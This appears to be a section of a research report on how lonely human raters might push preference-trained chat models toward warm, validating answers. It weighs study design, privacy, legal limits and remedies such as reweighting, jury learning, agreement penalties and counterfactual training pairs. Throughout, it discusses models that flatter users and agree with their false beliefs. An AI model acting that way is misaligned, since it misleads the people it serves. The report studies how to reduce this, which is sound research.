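| Lonelier raters give more weight to warmth or validation after adjustment, and their labels produce a warmer or more validating model | Supports the claims that loneliness changes choices and that the change survives training. A survey of real raters must still show that they are lonelier than the target population. |
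| Choices differ, but the trained models do not | Weakens it, if the comparison of models was precise enough to detect a useful difference. |
| The groups choose almost alike, and the margin of error excludes a 5-point difference | Weakens it for raters like those tested. |
| Lonelier raters give less weight to warmth and validation | Contradicts it. Too many lonely raters would make a model cooler. |
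| The groups choose almost alike, but the margin of error is wide | Undecided. |
| The difference disappears after adjustment for depression | Undecided about the cause, although a lonelier pool could still produce a warmer model. |
| Raters choose warmer answers only when they are lonelier than usual | Supports an effect of a temporary state, not of a lasting trait. |
| An audit finds a model unusually validating towards distressed users | Undecided, because many causes predict this. |

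With 116 raters in each group and the assumed correlation, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so an estimate near zero would be evidence against effects much larger than that. The result would apply only to paid raters who compare answers to other people's messages. Testing thumbs ratings would require a separate experiment in which participants rate single answers to their own messages.

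### Consent and privacy

A loneliness score is sensitive, especially if the rater's employer can see it. Raters might fear losing work over a high score, and some would then hide their loneliness, which would distort the data. Taking part should be voluntary and have no effect on pay or future tasks. An independent research team could hold the scores and give the developer only group results.

Participants should know how researchers will use their answers. Ali and colleagues told their participants that the ratings would help to train future models, and the PRISM-X team obtained consent to link new answers to those from the earlier study. A loneliness experiment needs consent for both uses. Telling people beforehand that the experiment tests whether lonely raters like warm answers could change their choices, so the consent form could say that the study concerns social life and judgments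 of AI. Researchers would explain the full purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

Even with names removed, a rater's age, ethnicity and education can together identify them in a dataset, and publishing loneliness scores would then reveal theirs. Researchers could publish broad age bands and loneliness groups instead of exact ages and scores, and delete the key that links scores to accounts once the repeated measurements are complete.

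Raters who agree to share their loneliness scores may be less lonely than those who refuse. If some raters decline the loneliness questionnaire but allow the use of their labels, researchers can check whether they choose warm answers as often as those who complete it. A developer that only wants to know how lonely its raters are on average can avoid much of this problem with an anonymous survey, since it doesn't need to link scores to labels.

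## Reweighting, rater selection and other remedies

Developers can correct an unrepresentative rater pool by changing how much each rater's labels count or by recruiting different raters. Neither step removes the preference for validation that most people seem to share. Reducing that preference's effect requires changing what raters judge or how training uses their labels. Every remedy also requires deciding whose preferences the model should follow.

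### Whose preferences should count

A developer could aim to represent the general public, the model's users, or everyone affected by its answers. If 30% of raters are lonely, lonely people have too much influence when only 20% of the target population is lonely, but too little when the target is an app's users and half of them are lonely.

The friend in the quarrel example may never use the model, but its answer affects whether she gets an apology. Reweighting the existing raters would not represent her, because none of them judged the answers from her position. A developer could ask some raters to judge from her position, but they would only be guessing at her view.

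Lonely users have a good claim to influence a product they use. They may gain more from a comforting answer than other users lose from it. A developer who gave their choices less weight because they are lonely would be treating a circumstance of their lives as a defect in their judgment.

The main counterargument is that a choice made in the moment may not serve the person who makes it. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated validating answers higher but became less willing to apologise after reading them. The man in the quarrel might enjoy reading that he was right and then lose a friend over it.

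This argument applies equally to people who are not lonely, so it supports changing the question for every rater but doesn't justify giving lonely raters less weight. Doing so would require evidence that lonely people's momentary choices differ more from their considered interests than other people's do, and no known study has tested this.

A group's different tastes bias the rater pool only if the group's share of the raters differs from its share of the target population. A separate problem is that a label may not record what the rater would endorse on reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or discounting answers from people who had no real preference, improving the question when people make up a preference on the spot, and training on stable preferences even when raters disagree. Under this scheme, the developer should keep a lonely rater's preference for comfort if it is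 stable.

### Reweighting

Reweighting counts some raters' labels more and others' less so that the pool matches the target population. Each group's weight is

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

In the earlier worked example, lonely people make up 30% of the pool and 20% of the target population. Their weight is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, and everyone else's is 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14. Unequal weights make the data slightly less informative. The usual formula for the effective sample is

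effective share of the sample = (average weight)² / average squared weight

Here it gives 1 / 1.048, or about 95%, so 10,000 independent labels would be worth about 9,500. The warm answer's reward advantage falls from 0.568 to 0.512, exactly the target population's value. That removes only a tenth of the advantage, because the rest comes from preferences that a representative pool would also have.

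Survey researchers have used such weights for decades. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted them to training data by copying the labels of under-represented raters. They simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. For each of 3,000 tweets, a representative dataset had six labels from each type, and an unbalanced one had six from one type and three from the other. The corrected dataset used those three labels twice.

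They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of people who had called each tweet offensive in the original data. With unbalanced labels, the error grew as the two types disagreed more. With corrected labels, it stayed close to the error from representative labels. A standard accuracy score barely differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

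The correction worked less well for hate speech, which raters reported in only 16.7% of their labels. But it seemed to help with both tasks on tweets that split raters roughly evenly. If the same holds for chat answers, reweighting should matter most for messages like the one about the quarrel, where reasonable people disagree about which answer is better.

Copying labels also requires whole-number weights. The weights 0.67 and 1.14 both round to 1, which would leave the pool unchanged. Eckman and colleagues avoid this by first multiplying the weights by a constant. Multiplying by 10.5, for example, gives 7 copies of each lonely rater's labels and 12 of everyone else's. Applying the weights directly during training is simpler.

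*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied weighting to 57,750 real preference comparisons derived from 1,394 PRISM raters. Its method comes from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery that must meet demographic quotas. The study's quotas matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and marital status. The researchers trained one model on a single panel of 145 raters drawn this way, and another on all the raters, with each weighted by their chance of selection.

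An AI judge compared the models' answers using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, and the panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8%. The small gain from reweighting may not be due entirely to the demographic weights. The reweighted version also gave every rater the same number of votes before applying the weights, whereas the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who had made more comparisons.

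The panel's larger gain is harder to explain. The paper proves that reweighting everyone is equivalent, on average, to training on many randomly drawn panels, so better representation alone should not make one panel much better than reweighting. The researchers drew only one panel, and its members' preferences may have happened to match the judge's. The panel model was also trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. Shorter training narrowed the gaps slightly without changing the ranking. The evaluation did not measure warmth, so it shows only that changing the weights can change a model's behaviour.

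Giving each rater an equal vote could be useful for thumbs ratings. If lonely users rate more often than others, dividing each rating's weight by the number of ratings from that account removes their extra influence, and the developer doesn't have to ask anyone about loneliness. This suits a developer who wants to represent users rather than conversations, but it leaves out users who never rate.

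Some methods learn weights for training examples instead of calculating them from group shares. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies one to reward models because preference data is noisy and comes from many places. A developer might use such a method to favour labels that help predict the choices of a small representative group. How well this worked would depend on how carefully the developer recruited that group.

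### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot represent a group that is absent from the rater pool, because the formula divides by the group's share of the pool, which is zero. It works almost as badly for a very small group. Suppose only one of 40 raters is lonely, compared with one in six people in the target population. That rater's weight would be 6.7, so one person's preferences would stand in for every lonely person's. The 40 raters together would be only as informative as about 22 equally weighted raters.

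Adding more characteristics makes this worse. *balance* (2023), a guide to software for weighting survey samples, notes that the number of respondents with each combination of characteristics limits how many characteristics a researcher can use. Two loneliness groups, five age bands, two genders and four levels of education make 80 combinations, so a team of 40 would leave at least half of them empty. The citizens' assembly method avoids this by matching each characteristic separately, but a panel could then have the right number of lonely people and the right number of young people while nearly all its lonely members were young.

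Inaccurate answers can make reweighting harmful. Suppose that 30% of raters are lonely but half of them hide it, while an anonymous survey correctly finds that 20% of the public is lonely. The developer counts only 15% of raters as lonely and gives them a weight of 1.33. Lonely raters' true share of influence then rises from 30% to 34%, further from the 20% target. If the public hid loneliness as often as raters did, reweighting would lower that share, but only to 26%.

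Whether reweighting lowers or raises lonely raters' influence also depends on the estimate of population loneliness used as the benchmark. If 30% of the pool is lonely, the World Health Organization's estimate gives lonely raters a weight of 0.56, while the higher estimate of one person in three gives them 1.11.

Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting raters by a characteristic reduces bias only if that characteristic is related to the labels. If lonely and non-lonely raters choose alike, reweighting by loneliness slightly reduces precision and has no other effect. Weighting by age and education would be easier, but these are weak proxies for loneliness.

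### Methods that keep groups apart

Reweighting still produces a single score that blends everyone's preferences. Other methods model groups or individuals separately and combine them later.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury and combines its members' predicted verdicts. In the worked example, a jury with two lonely members out of ten would give the warm answer average support of 62.5%, the same as reweighting. Using a majority vote instead would exaggerate the preference, as any majority vote does.

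Jury learning depends on predicting individual raters' judgments well. When Xu and colleagues compared it with their own model and several others, jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxic comments. Predicting how jurors who are lonely would judge warmth would also require preference data that record raters' loneliness.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a proof that one reward model must fit some groups badly. If a group makes up a share η of the raters, the distance between the single reward model's parameters and those that would suit the group is at least

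ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer. The minimum distance grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Reducing lonely raters' influence from 30% to 20% would raise this distance by about a seventh. This is a deliberate tradeoff in representing the public, since a score that fits everyone on average will fit a small group less closely.

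Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn several reward models. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group each rater resembles and refitting each group's reward model, so the developer does not need to ask raters about loneliness. The chat model is then trained to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one test, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The researchers report that their method outperformed existing ones on two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

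The algorithm might not identify a lonely minority as a separate group, because raters may differ more in their taste for length than in their taste for warmth. It is also hard to decide which group is worst off, because preference labels show only the difference between two responses' scores, so each group's scale has an arbitrary zero point.

In the earlier case, the plain answer is better by 0.52 units of quality, but lonely raters prefer the warm answer by 0.48, while ordinary raters prefer the plain one by 0.12. If the plain answer scores zero for both groups, the warm answer scores 0.48 for lonely raters and −0.12 for ordinary ones, so the rule rejects the warm answer because ordinary raters score it lower. If the warm answer scores zero for both, the plain answer scores −0.48 for lonely raters and 0.12 for ordinary ones, so the rule rejects the plain answer because lonely raters score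 it lower. The raters' choices are the same either way, so the developer has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the untrained model's answers.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing prediction errors, which depend only on gaps between scores. It adjusts the chat model directly, without a separate reward model, to reduce the error for whichever group it predicts worst. Because this can hurt average performance, the paper also proposes a compromise:

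(1 − χ) × weighted average error across groups + χ × error for the worst-predicted group

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary reweighting, and setting it to 1 considers only the worst-predicted group.

This method could leave a lonely minority with no influence. In the original worked example, where the answers are equal in quality, ordinary raters choose the warm answer 59.9% of the time and lonely raters 73.1%. Ordinary raters' choices are closer to 50/50, so they are harder to predict. With χ at 1, training would fit ordinary raters alone and give the warm answer an advantage of 0.40, compared with 0.512 for the target population. If the groups disagreed about which answer was better, as in the case above, training would score the two answers equally, whatever the size of each group.

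Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible scores and need no group labels. A developer could train the chat model on a low point in that range, such as the tenth percentile, instead of the average. Answers that a minority strongly disliked would then score badly. This would protect lonely people who found blunt answers hurtful, but it would also protect people who found sympathy patronising, so the model might become blander.

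### Choosing and supporting raters

Quotas correct the rater pool before rating begins. If the target population is 20% lonely, a developer could recruit eight lonely people for a team of 40. This prevents chance from producing a team with three or 13 lonely raters, although the eight may still have unusual tastes. Strict quotas on many characteristics exclude many people. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 raters, about a tenth of the people available.

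Excluding lonely raters altogether would make the pool less representative. In the example, the warm answer's reward advantage would fall to 0.40, about 0.11 below the target population's value. With the original pool, it was only about 0.06 above that value, so exclusion would make the error about twice as large, in the opposite direction. It would also leave out the preferences of people whom the model serves.

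Breaks, shorter shifts and counselling could reduce temporary strain and may be worth providing for the raters' own sake, but they are unlikely to change loneliness that has lasted for years. To learn whether they also affect the labels, a developer could randomly give some raters more breaks or fewer distressing assignments and compare their choices with other raters' choices on the same pairs. Comparing raters only with colleagues on the same shift would not work, because people under the same strain may agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack records of breaks, workload, support and the material a rater saw earlier, so developers would need to start keeping them.

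### Legal limits

Laws on disability and health data restrict what a developer may ask raters. In the United States, Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. They may ask existing employees such questions only if the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A loneliness scale may not be covered by these rules, since loneliness is not a diagnosis, but a depression questionnaire is much more likely to be.

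The Act also restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the employer can justify them. Because depression can be a disability and often accompanies loneliness, a rule excluding lonely raters could be unlawful even if the developer never asked about depression. However, Title I protects employees and job applicants, so it may not cover the many crowd workers who are independent contractors.

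Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 4 defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal a person's health status. A depression score fits this definition, and a loneliness score might too, especially if the developer treats it as a sign of poor mental health. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if raters believe they will lose work by refusing.

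An anonymous survey avoids many of these problems, but a developer cannot use it to identify whose labels to reweight. An independent organisation could hold the scores and give the developer only the weights. With only two groups, lonely and not lonely, the developer could still tell from a weight of 0.67 that a rater is lonely. Calculating the weights from several characteristics would make loneliness harder to infer.

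### Changing the question

Developers can also try to collect labels that depend less on how comforting an answer feels in the moment, for example by having someone other than the user judge it. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues are right about users who rate answers to their own messages. An independent rater is less likely to share the user's mistaken belief, but may still choose the validating answer because it seems kinder. The rater also knows less about the user's life, and developers need the user's permission to show private conversations to strangers.

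Another option is to ask for ratings later. A week after the quarrel, the man might have apologised or lost touch with his friend, and he could say whether the answer had helped. A delay would allow the pleasure of validation to fade, much as the appeal of friendly models faded in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But if a validating answer persuaded him that he was right, he might still praise it. People who reply to a follow-up may also differ from those who do not. No known study has trained a chat model on delayed ratings to see whether it becomes less validating.

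A rubric replaces a general question such as "Which answer is better?" with specific ones. For the quarrel, raters might judge whether the answer acknowledges the man's feelings, considers the friend's reasons and suggests a reasonable next step. They would then have less freedom to read "helpful" as "comforting", and the developer could decide how much each part counts. A rubric also gives more power to whoever writes it. One way to share that power is to involve the public, as in the citizens' assembly experiment, where about 1,000 people wrote and voted on the 75 principles used. People voting on a principle are also less likely to be swayed by a particular comforting answer.

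### Discounting suspect choices

A developer can keep the original question but give less weight to choices that look mistaken. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability D that a known reasoning error influenced a choice. They turned this into a trust value and added it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

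trust = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(trust × (r(A) − r(B)))

Trust falls below one half when D exceeds the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. For example, if θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 has a trust value of 0.98, while one with a D of 0.9 has a trust value of 0.02. When training begins with equal scores, each choice moves them in proportion to its trust, so one trusted choice can outweigh three distrusted ones.

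That is what happened in their experiments, which used textbook errors such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. The researchers simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, and these labels favoured the mistaken answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a chat model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and less than 2% of the time after the usual training. With adjusted trust, it gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, and its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

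The method depends on a judge that can recognise the error. Compared with ordinary training, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for four types that it detected less than 55% of the time. This is a concern for bias towards validation, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly favoured flattery. A judge with the same preference might treat raters who chose the honest answer as unreliable.

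Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They defend their method by limiting it to errors that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments. But wanting comfort after a quarrel is not an error of logic, unlike a wrong answer to the bank teller question, which can be proved wrong. A fairer use of the method would discount a choice only when the facts show that the chosen answer is wrong, such as when it tells the man he did nothing wrong although his friend was caring for a sick parent. Because the judge considers the chosen answer as well as the topic, raters who chose well on the same message would keep their full weight.

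### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Their aim is to stop training from making agreement more common while changing the trained model as little as possible. They prove that the smallest correction for a given message is

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(m(agree) / m(correct)))

As before, β is the optimisation pressure. m(agree) is the average of exp(βr) across the starting model's agreeing answers, and m(correct) is the same average across its corrections. If m(correct) is already at least as large as m(agree), the penalty is zero.

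Suppose the worked example has only two answers, a warm one that agrees with a false belief and a plain one that corrects it. The penalty would be 0.568, which cancels the warm answer's whole reward advantage, both the 0.057 that comes from the extra lonely raters and the 0.512 that a representative pool would produce. This would require no information about who the raters are. A warm answer that corrected the user would receive no penalty.

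The penalty keeps agreement at its starting level, so it would not fix a model that agreed too often before preference training. It also requires software that detects agreement and some way to know that the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer supports the user only by leaving things out, and training may favour flattering answers that the software misses. In personal conflicts, a developer who could not tell who was right might penalise all agreement, and the model would then be less likely to support people who deserved it.

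Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman selected the highest-scoring of several answers rather than retraining the chat model. It remains to be shown that the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

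### Adding counterfactual training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models with new examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon or flattery, and used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on these pairs, with the original chosen answer still marked as better.

Reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on a general test stayed about the same. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

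For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models had favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so further training against flattery moved them further from people's choices. This is a failure for a developer who wants to match human preferences, but one who believes that people like flattery too much might accept it. The experiment did not measure whether the new scores led to better advice.

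The design could also train the reward model to penalise kindness, if the altered answer is kinder in tone and also wrongly sides with the user. In the quarrel example, both answers should open with the same sympathy, and only the rejected one should tell the man he was right. The dataset should also include cases where the user really is right, with the answer that agrees with them marked as better, so that the model does not learn to criticise everyone.

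### Which problem each remedy addresses

The table separates the effect of having too many lonely raters from the preference for validation that a representative pool would also show.

| Remedy | Too many lonely raters | A shared preference for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, quotas and representative panels | Corrects it if the loneliness data are accurate | Leaves it in place |
| Jury learning | Corrects it if the developer chooses a representative jury | Leaves it in place |
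| Maximising the worst-off group's reward, or reducing the worst-predicted group's error | Makes group size matter less, but may favour either group | Leaves it in place if all groups share it |
| Excluding lonely raters | Replaces it with the opposite error | Reduces it only if lonely raters like validation more |
| Breaks and support | Does not change who is in the pool | Could reduce any part caused by strain |
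| Independent or delayed ratings | Does not guarantee a representative pool | Could reduce it, but remains untested |
| Rubrics | Leave less room for differences in taste | Reduce it if the rubric rewards sound judgment |
| Discounting suspect choices | Reduces the effect if the judge spots mistaken choices | Reduces it under the same condition |
| Agreement penalty | Cancels the effect on agreement with false beliefs | Cancels the same effect, whoever the raters are |
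| Counterfactual training pairs | Could offset the effect in the reward model | Could offset it, but may overcorrect |

The last three remedies do not require loneliness scores, so a developer could try them before anyone knows whether lonely raters choose differently. The developer would have to decide when validation is wrong, and a representative group of people could help.
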